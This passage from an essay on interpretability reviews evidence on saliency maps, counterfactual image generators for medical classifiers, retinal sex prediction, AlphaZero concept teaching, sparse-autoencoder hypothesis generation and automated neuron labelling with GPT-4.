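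In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) intervened on the full model instead. He gave small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and overwrote 12 neurons so that the model preferred the intermediate answer, "France". This worked for 28 model-question pairs. In 17 of them, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons was enough to change the preference.

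However, different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of the performance. Some of the variation between circuits evidently comes from the method used to find them.

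Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Several explanations of a network could also be useful for predicting or controlling it. But someone who wants to know which rule the network follows needs stricter criteria than the current ones.

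### What the maps are good for

Defenders of saliency maps can accept much of this, because they often use the maps for a simpler purpose. In MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, the researcher Yilun Zhou says that if a tumour-detection model's map highlights a watermark instead of the tumour, developers have a reason to suspect a shortcut. He also thinks explanations could point scientists to patterns in X-rays that doctors don't know about or have thought irrelevant.

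The theorem applies to watermarks too, so developers cannot tell from a map alone whether the model uses one. But they can cover the watermark and run the model again, much as Gichoya's team covered highlighted regions in X-rays. They then need the map only to decide where to look, and a false lead wastes little effort. This works best for crude shortcuts that people recognise on sight. It helps much less when the signal is spread over the whole image or the highlighted region looks ordinary.

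### Whether explanations help people judge a model

Studies with doctors have found small benefits or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists made diagnoses with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their accuracy, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations; 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts scored 81.7% with saliency maps and 75% without, but with so few experts the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that saliency maps and scores for facial regions had little effect on how well clinicians diagnosed genetic conditions from faces.

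Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. Heatmaps and similar scores more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but the effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. Explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts did better in several studies, though the reviewers consider the evidence fragile.

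A poor explanation can mislead people about a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers. Some saw maps of whatever stands out in the picture, which contain no information about the classifier, and they predicted less accurately than people who saw no map. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment in which implausible explanations led participants to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy.

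People often do not notice when an explanation has not helped them. In Baer's study, 59% of participants with fully correct maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among participants with the two least accurate kinds of map, 40% and 37% agreed, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

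## Using image generators to show what a classifier responds to

A counterfactual image can show which property of a region a classifier responds to, which a heatmap cannot. It shows the same picture with that property changed, next to the classifier's new output. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced the StylEx method, gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. An explanation might be that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%.

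Adjusting an image's pixels directly until the classifier's output changes usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original to people. Researchers therefore use an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, and consider only changes that the generator can produce.

The generator also has to take the classifier into account. A generator trained only to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of pneumonia will draw whatever distinguishes the two groups in the data, including differences that the classifier ignores. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) therefore added the classifier's output to the generator's training. In its user study, the altered X-rays gave people without medical training a better understanding of how a pneumonia classifier worked than two kinds of heatmap did. Pneumonia mostly appears as cloudiness,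 and a heatmap can mark a lung but can't show it becoming cloudier.

### How StylEx works

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to medical images in four steps. They first trained a classifier, C, and checked that it could make the prediction at all.

Next they trained a generator on the same images. StylEx is based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator labels as real. Ordinary GANs start from random numbers, but StylEx has an encoder that compresses a real image x into a list of numbers. The generator receives this list and the classifier's output for x, converts them into 5,952 "style coordinates", and redraws the image as x′. Each coordinate controls some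 aspect of the picture.

The generator and encoder learn by reducing a loss with three parts:

L = L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls

- L_adv, the adversarial loss, is low when the discriminator mistakes x′ for a real image.
- L_rec, the reconstruction loss, measures how much x′ differs from x, both pixel by pixel and on a measure of perceived similarity.
- L_cls, the classifier loss, measures how much the classifier's output for x′ differs from its output for x.

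The classifier loss is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

L_cls = Σ C(x) ln[C(x) / C(x′)]

where the sum covers the possible classes. If the classifier gives a 90% probability that a retina is a man's, but only 60% for the redrawn version, the loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. If the two outputs agree, it is zero. Without this term, the generator could draw a convincing retina and leave out the faint detail that the classifier uses.

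In the third step, the team searched for coordinates that affect the classifier. They discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, producing about 7.8 million altered images per classifier. To pass, a coordinate had to change the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, usually about 10% of each class or 20% of one, and push the prediction in opposite directions when raised and lowered. If both changes favour the same class, the images have probably become too distorted for the classifier's output to be informative.

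Finally, a panel of experts watched animations of the same coordinate changing in five images, along with the classifier's predictions. They tried to describe the change and explain why it might help the classifier.

### What the altered images showed

Lang and colleagues tested eight classifiers on photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. The table lists the changes the panel examined in detail.

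| Prediction | AUC | Changes that made the prediction more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Front of the eye** | | |
| Cataract | 0.87 | Cloudy spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the retina |
| High blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid edges; thinner pale ring around the cornea |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Less prominent blood vessels on the eye's surface; thicker eyeliner |
| **Retina** | | |
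| Smoker | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries |
| Male | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina |
| **Chest X-ray** | | |
| Abnormal | 0.97 | Larger left side of the heart; wider area between the lungs; darker image |
| Black | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones; lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs |

Doctors already knew many of these signs. The cataract classifier was a deliberate check on the method, since doctors can see cataracts in such photographs, and the method recovered two familiar signs. Wider veins in smokers and narrower arteries in people with high blood pressure are also known, although nobody uses them to identify smokers or diagnose high blood pressure.

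Other changes exposed confounders. Eyeliner isn't directly connected to haemoglobin, but women are more likely both to wear it and to have low haemoglobin. The team had also trained the same classifier to predict sex, and thickening the eyeliner made it more likely to predict "female" too.

Darker X-rays made the "abnormal" prediction more likely. (Lang and colleagues call these images underexposed in their summary but overexposed in their results.) The panel's explanation was that X-rays taken in bed vary more in exposure and usually show sicker patients.

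A few cues were unfamiliar. The panel suggested that pale eyelid edges might be a sign of disease in the eyelids' oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. It also listed make-up and irritants as possible explanations.

The result for sex is harder to interpret. Earlier research suggested that the vessels behind the retina should be less visible in men, not more. The panel suspected that the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation. It examined only one of the six coordinates that passed the filter for sex, and the study did not measure how much of the AUC of 0.94 depends on that one. A coordinate can pass the filter even if changing it shifts the prediction in only a minority of images, and the change is larger than the difference between most pairs of real images. The study therefore identified a possible cue but left the detection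 gap for sex mostly unexplained.

### Why the panel included social scientists

After an animation makes a cue visible, people still have to work out why the cue is associated with the condition, and the reason may not be biological. The X-ray panel therefore had a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two specialists in social and health research, an expert on how people use technology, and a scientist with broad medical experience. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. Clinicians first described each change, then the social scientists added their notes, and everyone reviewed the notes independently before the group discussed them.

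For example, a pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, so the medical experts expected a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar. But the classifier associated a thicker ring with lower blood sugar. Researchers who knew the dataset pointed out that it came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this explanation.

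For race, the radiologist noted that denser bones stand out more on an X-ray. Other panel members said that nutrition and environment also affect bone density, so the panel did not attribute the difference to biology. Bones are unlikely to be the whole signal, because Gichoya's networks still predicted race well from X-rays with capped brightness.

The collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken from the front, usually in bed. The panel expected more of these X-rays for Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, but the classifier associated high collarbones with other patients. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a blog post about the study, report that the mix of views in the dataset matched the classifier's behaviour. X-rays from the front made up 75.9% of the images of White patients and 68.9% of those of Black patients. This difference is too small to explain much, because the view alone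 distinguishes the two groups' images with an AUC of about 0.54.

Across the eight classifiers, 42 coordinates passed the filter. The panel did not have time to discuss them all, so one expert in each field chose which to include, 15 in total. The criteria included whether the change was easy to see and looked physiologically plausible. This was a sensible way to save time, but it probably removed some cues that people have no name or explanation for, and those are the most interesting ones for closing a detection gap.

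### Steering a diffusion model

More recent tools use diffusion models, which tend to train more reliably than GANs and produce better images. During training, an algorithm adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used this process to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Their method, classifier guidance, adjusts the picture at every step:

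next image = denoised image + a × (direction that raises the target class) − λ × (direction that leads away from the original) + a little noise

The classifier's gradient supplies the first direction. The numbers a and λ set the weights of the two directions. To preserve more of the original eye, the team ran only half the usual number of noise-adding steps before starting to remove the noise.

An ordinary classifier's gradients often produced lesions that were hardly noticeable, much like the changes in an adversarial example. The team therefore trained a second classifier to resist adversarial changes. Its gradients produced clear lesions, but its accuracy averaged 74% over healthy and diseased eyes, compared with 81% for the first. As a compromise, the team used the second classifier's gradient direction but kept it within a fixed angle of the first one's.

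This makes the pictures more useful to doctors but possibly less faithful to the ordinary classifier. If that classifier relies partly on patterns people can't see, the generator may replace them with visible patterns that matter more to the second classifier.

### Whether experts can spot the generated images

To test whether generated retinal photographs looked real, Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three photographs, one of them generated, for up to 20 seconds. The participants picked out the generated one 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Images from an older method, which altered the picture without a diffusion model, were much easier to detect, and the ophthalmologists found about 90% of them.

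In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether eyes had retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. The test used only 20 images of each type, and the team had picked generated images that most participants had already mistaken for real.

The method worked less well on OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists recognized two-thirds of the generated "healthy" scans as generated. When the generator removed severe disease, it filled the holes with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the retina's normal thickness. When it added drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, the bumps were suspiciously regular.

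The generator also failed to draw the most advanced retinopathy. It usually drew a few scattered haemorrhages instead, probably because fewer than 500 of the 46,921 training images from the team's main source showed the two most severe stages.

Choosing λ involves another compromise. At 0.7, the generator stayed so close to the original that 27% of the images of diseased eyes it was supposed to make healthy did not change class. At 0.3, only 6% failed, but at 0.2 the generator also redrew the blood vessels. A viewer who saw only the images made at 0.2 might conclude that the classifier relied on the shape of the vessels.

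Doctors could judge these images because they already knew what retinopathy looks like. They could not check an image of an unknown cue in the same way. Even a perfectly realistic lesion may not be the one the classifier uses.

### Redrawing tumour tissue

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, developed a tool called MoPaDi for microscope images of tumours. An encoder compresses a small square of tissue, called a tile, into a list of 512 numbers, z. A diffusion model can redraw the tile from this list and a noisy version of the original. To alter the tile, the team changes the list:

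new z = z + a × d

Here d is the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class, and a is the step size. Increasing a gives a series of pictures in which the tissue gradually changes.

Pathology labels often apply to a whole patient rather than to a tile. For such labels, the classifier combines many tiles into one prediction, and the team redraws the five that contributed most to it.

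| Change of class | AUC | AUC on outside patients | What changed in the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer: to high microsatellite instability | 0.73 | 0.67 | Fewer glands; more mucus, solid growth and immune cells |
| Liver cancer: hepatocellular to bile-duct type | 0.96 | 0.85 | More gland-like structures |
| Lung cancer: squamous to adenocarcinoma | 0.91 | 0.77 | Glands and mucus appear; keratin recedes |
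| Breast cancer: ductal to lobular | 0.86 | 0.70 | Glands disappear; tumour cells lie singly |

Microsatellite instability is a genetic sign of faulty DNA repair. The changes in the first row match what pathologists already associate with it, and those in the other rows largely match the known differences between the cancer types.

In one of several checks, Žigutytė and colleagues showed four raters a mix of real and generated tiles. The raters mistook 41.7% of the generated tiles for real ones. They were more accurate on the real tiles, so they could often tell the difference.

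Three other classifiers, built on different pathology models, also shifted their predictions towards the target class when given the altered bowel tiles. This is evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one network. But all of the classifiers were trained on data from the same patients, so they could share a confounder.

One possible confounder is the dye that makes tissue visible under a microscope, because its colour varies between hospitals and some of the altered tiles had visibly changed colour. The team therefore made two hybrids of each pair of tiles, one with only the new colour and one with only the new tissue structure. They then calculated a Shapley value for the colour:

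colour's share = ½ [(colour only − original) + (both − structure only)]

Each term is the classifier's score for that version of the tile. For changes towards high instability, the median score rose by 8.9. The median share was 7.4 for structure and 1.1 for colour. These figures are approximate because software cannot separate colour from structure perfectly, but colour seems to play only a small part.

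An altered tile can change class without looking like typical tissue of the new class. Some altered lung tiles that the classifier labelled adenocarcinoma still had features of squamous cancer. Lobular breast tiles redrawn as ductal still had more connective tissue and fewer epithelial cells than real ductal ones. If the generator drew these tiles correctly, the classifiers need only some of the features a pathologist would look for. But the generator may have left something out, and we can't tell from the pictures alone which explanation is right.

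### Cues that the pictures miss or mix up

A generator may change two correlated properties together. If the people in a dataset who wear eyeliner also tend to wear mascara, one coordinate could control both, and raising it would not show which one changed the prediction. The classifier might even be responding to a change that people cannot see, with the visible change only a side effect. Researchers could test whether eyeliner alone affects the prediction by painting only the eyeliner onto the original photograph and running the classifier again.

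An image generator can draw a signal correctly and people may still not see it. In the earlier example of 10,000 faint pixels, nobody could see the change that a perfect generator would make, and even a change ten times larger would look like slightly more grain. Methods like StylEx therefore work best for cues that form a recognisable shape, colour or texture. StylEx also needs images taken in a standard way, and Lang and colleagues expect it to work less well on ordinary photographs of skin, in which the background, lighting and camera angle vary.

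Lang and colleagues found cases in which experts could plainly see the difference an animation showed but could neither describe it clearly nor explain it. Such an animation narrows the detection gap without giving people a rule they can write down.

Even when a cue is easy to name, its link to the condition in patients is only a hypothesis. Raising the eyeliner coordinate increases the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, but wearing eyeliner does not lower haemoglobin. To find out whether pale eyelid edges accompany high blood sugar, researchers would have to measure them in real photographs, preferably of new patients.

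## Turning a model's cue into knowledge people can test and learn

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) measured differences between male and female retinas in photographs, then taught the results to ophthalmologists. They used pictures of what a neural network responds to only as a source of ideas, and tested each idea on photographs that had played no part in training the network.

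### From 14 hypotheses to five

The team first trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. On new photographs, its AUC was 0.658 for a public collection and 0.728 for images from Vancouver General Hospital. The Google network that reached an AUC of 0.97 was trained on about 540 times as many images.

Next, the team looked at heatmaps and photographs that an algorithm had altered to make the network more likely to classify them as male or female. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels. The "male" versions had more thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The team derived 14 hypotheses from these observations, including that men's vessels have more branches.

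In the third phase, the team measured all 14 properties in 100 other photographs and selected nine that differed between men and women. A tenth also had a p-value below 0.05, but they did not retest it. In the fourth phase, they measured the nine selected properties in another 400 photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five differences remained statistically significant. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

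| Measurement | In 100 photographs | In 400 photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Darkness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
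| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |
| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |

Every difference shrank in the larger set, as expected when researchers select the most promising results from a small sample, because some look large by luck. If the team had stopped at 100 photographs, they would have reported four differences that almost vanish with more photographs and exaggerated the other five.

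Because the datasets are separate, the method can also tolerate bad heatmaps. This matters because the team made its heatmaps partly with guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' checks.

The evidence for the five results is weaker than the p-values indicate, because the 500 photographs came from only 367 patients. Some patients contributed both eyes, and a person's two eyes tend to be alike. Two of the five results were also only narrowly significant (adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048). The tests support the claim that men's retinal vessels branch more, but the team did not check whether the network uses the branches. They could have done so by adding or removing branches in a photograph and running the network again.

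### What the ophthalmologists learned

Delavari and colleagues then showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each pair showing one man's eye and one woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. After 15 minutes of training, made up of a presentation on the verified differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they scored 65.9%. Thirty-one people who had never worked with retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the doctors' years of examining retinas gave them no advantage.

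How much of the signal is this? Picking the man's photograph from a pair is the same task that AUC measures, so 65.9% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. The earlier formula for adding weak cues gives the best score that the five features could achieve together. If they are independent, the squares of their separations add up:

d = √(0.299² + 0.272² + 0.243² + 0.206² + 0.194²) = 0.55

AUC = Φ(0.55/√2) = 0.65

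Three of the five describe the same network of vessels, so they are probably far from independent. If those three contain the same information, the AUC drops to 0.62.

The squared separation d² shows how far this is from the networks' performance:

| Classifier | AUC | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five features, if independent | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The team's network, on Vancouver photographs | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
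| Google's network | 0.97 | 2.66 | 7.07 |

By this measure, the five features could account for about 40% of what the team's own network achieved, but only about 4% of what Google's did. Matching an AUC of 0.97 would take around 117 independent features of the same average size. The comparison is rough, since the networks used data from different patients and the formula assumes bell curves, but the five features miss most of the signal regardless of these details.

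Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants had learned everything the team extracted from the network, because people and network ended up with similar scores. But they could have reached similar scores using different cues. The participants had also practised with feedback, and might have picked up other differences that way. A comparison group that got the feedback without the presentation would have helped to separate the effects of each. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that the imperfect accuracy indicates that more differences remain to be discovered.

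### Starting from anatomy instead

Takehiro Yamashita's team in Japan predicted sex from hand-measured features that it chose using clinical knowledge. Its score of 77.9% is higher than the five features could reach. (Delavari's team calls this figure an accuracy, while others call it an AUC.) Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's team tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. If there were no real differences, 40 independent tests at the 5% threshold would still have an 87% chance of producing at least one false positive. Delavari's team also points out that a network may not use features that people chose in advance.

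The first objection is weaker for the angles between blood vessels, because another team found them using a different method. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a published reply to Yamashita, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a network on UK Biobank photographs that reached 82.9% accuracy. They slid a grey square across photographs to see where covering the image changed the output. This drew their attention to the vessels near the optic disc, and they found that the angles between these vessels correlate with sex. They did not find Yamashita's colour differences, but they had processed the photographs in a way that evens out colour.

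Dieck and colleagues also used their network to reject one explanation of how it identifies female retinas. In most women, each cell randomly switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore lack this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it evidently doesn't depend on the pattern.

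Their attempt at teaching was less successful. In an online quiz, 210 people read a tutorial on the vessel angles, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then judged 50 more. They averaged 54%. Delavari's result was higher partly because choosing from a pair is easier than judging a single photograph, but 65.9% on pairs still corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

Yamashita's group has since raised its own figure to 80.4%, but *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* still describes the group's measurements as insufficient. Even an incomplete list of named features can help explain why a signal exists. The group combines its measurements into an index of how typically male or female a retina looks. Among both men and women, eyes with a more "male" index tended to be longer from front to back. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average,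 so part of the signal may come from the shape of the eyeball.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Unlike the retinal researchers, those who studied the chess program AlphaZero had no good name for what they taught. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, taught itself chess and plays better than any person. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search explores how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

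They represent a concept as a direction v among the network's activations. To find one, they take a position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with one that it considered and rejected. They look for a direction along which the preferred continuation scores at least as high at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation. Many directions meet this condition, so the team favours sparse ones, in which most numbers are zero. They also compare the preferred continuation with several rejected ones, which makes a direction less likely to fit by coincidence. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

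A direction found this way could still be noise, or an idea that every strong player knows, so the team applied two filters. The first tested whether the concept could be taught. The team collected positions that fit the direction, trained another AI player, whose play did not yet reflect the concept, on AlphaZero's moves in them, and checked whether that player improved in similar positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, according to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

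The second filter, for novelty, kept only directions containing information that is present in the activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from the activations from human games. This is an indirect test, because a grandmaster may know an idea that seldom comes up in the sampled human games.

In one of the resulting positions, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and press the attack on an exposed king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues say the concept roughly involves manoeuvres across the whole board, but that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

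So they taught by example. The grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that shared a concept, and then tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. This is encouraging but thin evidence. If the lessons did nothing and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The study compares the players only with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. It also measures how often they agreed with AlphaZero on selected puzzles, not whether they won more games.

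Another program provides some evidence that chess networks move away from human concepts as they compute. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers might contain concepts that people lack, or they might just have discarded information the network no longer needed to choose its move.

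### Hypotheses from text

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can search for cues without examining heatmaps or game positions by hand. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts but may be a poor choice for acting on concepts that people already know, where simpler methods often do better.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome. A language model first represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the embeddings into features, and a regression picks the features that best predict the outcome. For each of these features, the language model GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and proposes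 a label that distinguishes them, which becomes a hypothesis.

To test the hypotheses, another language model marks which new texts fit each label, and the team checks whether the marks predict the outcome. The team generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, and 45 of the 60 were significant after correction for multiple tests. Three other methods each produced at most 24 significant hypotheses.

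One dataset came from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and those that asked a question got fewer. Five hypotheses from an earlier study predicted which headline got more clicks with an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 significant new ones raised this to 0.70.

#### When a label loses the signal

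A feature can predict an outcome well while its label does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (share of texts without the property)

Precision is how often the feature is active when the label fits, and recall is how often the label fits when the feature is active. If the shares differ for the feature and the label, the formula uses the smaller share.

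Suppose a feature and its label each apply to 5% of texts, and precision and recall are both 0.8. Then δ is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Fourteen of the 15 significant headline hypotheses had a separation below 0.21. For effects of this size, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the label is very accurate, so the support for the hypotheses comes from the test on new texts.

The wording of a label can make a large difference to how much it explains. For one feature of restaurant reviews, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation in ratings. A vaguer label for the same feature, about the restaurant trying to deal with a complaint, explained 0.3%.

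The team also measured where the predictive signal was lost, which was not possible in Delavari's study of the retina. For headlines, the largest loss came in the first step, when the SAE replaced the embeddings. For reviews, the largest loss came when labels replaced features, and the share of variation explained fell by 6 percentage points. For speeches in the US Congress, where the outcome was the speaker's party, replacing features with labels lost no signal, and the only loss came from reducing the 4,096 features to 20.

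#### What a significant hypothesis is worth

People can learn little from a hypothesis even if it passes every test. Six of the 15 significant findings about restaurant reviews concern bad service or rude staff in slightly different words. In Congress, speeches that contained "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 percentage points more likely to come from Republicans. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and so handled more of the routine business, which probably explains the difference better than their views do.

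*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method to control for confounders. Researchers specify factors to hold constant, and the regression then picks features that help predict the outcome after accounting for those factors. This works only for confounders that someone has thought of and recorded. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs large-scale hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for that many hypotheses.

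Other researchers have applied the approach to texts that involve AI. Peng and colleagues cite a study of the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for readable signs of AI-written text that are strong enough to build a detector from.

### Hypotheses from biological models

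Biology is a natural place to look for new knowledge in models, but the features are harder to label. Most people can read ten headlines and judge whether a label fits, but they can't do the same with protein sequences. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language-model labeller for a network that predicts protein structures. The labeller turns each biological label into a prediction that could prove false, so that a label is not accepted just because it sounds right. The work of labelling is another obstacle, since SAEs produce ever more features.

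Features can also match known biology without showing what researchers most want to know, which is how genes control one another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted over 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. Many features corresponded to known groups of genes or interacting proteins. But knowing that genes are active together doesn't reveal which of them controls the others. Kendiukhov looked in the features for such control by 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, and found signs of it for only five, even after adding data from several tissues.

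A second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), examines how one feature affects another. Kendiukhov removed features, recorded how later ones responded, and compared the results with experiments that reduced the activity of individual genes in real cells. The direction of the model's effects matched the experiments 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Removing a feature shows what causes what inside the model. But if the model learned only which genes are active together, even a perfect account of its workings will be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes a gene.

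### Which cues people can learn

A cue is easiest to learn when it depends mostly on one visible property. Delavari and colleagues mention the classic case of telling the sex of day-old chicks, which was thought to require years of practice. After researchers did the hard part of identifying one simple distinguishing feature, beginners who were told about it quickly matched the professionals.

Predicting sex from the retina is different because the known features are weak. Men's retinal vessels are about 2% longer in total than women's, but total length varies by about 10% within each sex. Researchers in any hospital can check this difference with software, but nobody could judge it reliably by eye. People can therefore test some cues that they cannot learn to see, though a doctor would need the measuring software to use them.

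The chess study suggests that people can sometimes learn a cue without having a name for it. They then need examples that share the cue but differ in most other ways, and enough feedback to tell whether they have understood. Testing examples on an AI pupil first can help to choose which ones experts should spend time on. The 97.6% of directions that failed this test all fitted AlphaZero's preferences in some position, but examples of them did not help the AI pupil. Human pupils, though, may miss ideas that an AI pupil learns and grasp others that it doesn't.

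When a cue is made up of thousands of faint differences, such as the 10,000 pixels described earlier, people cannot learn it from a name or from examples. But researchers can still test whether it predicts the disease in new patients.

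## Language models that describe and experiment on other networks

HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to label features because reading the examples behind thousands of them would take people too long. Researchers call this automated interpretability, the use of AI models to write or test explanations of the parts of other models. In its simplest form, a language model writes one description from a fixed set of examples. In more recent systems, the model also chooses experiments and revises its description based on the results.

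### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They followed three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate the neuron most strongly, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
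2. Another copy of GPT-4 receives the description and some test texts, but not the neuron's activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program compares these simulated activations with the real ones.

The score is the correlation between the two:

score = average of (a − ā)(s − s̄) / (σₐσₛ)

Here a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their averages, and σₐ and σₛ are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

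The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains "stop" five times after "don't", five times after "won't" and ten times elsewhere, and that the feature is equally active whenever it is active at all. If the simulator applies each description correctly, the scores are:

| Description | Precision | Recall | Score |
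|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| The word "stop" | 50% | 100% | 0.70 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 50% | 0.71 |

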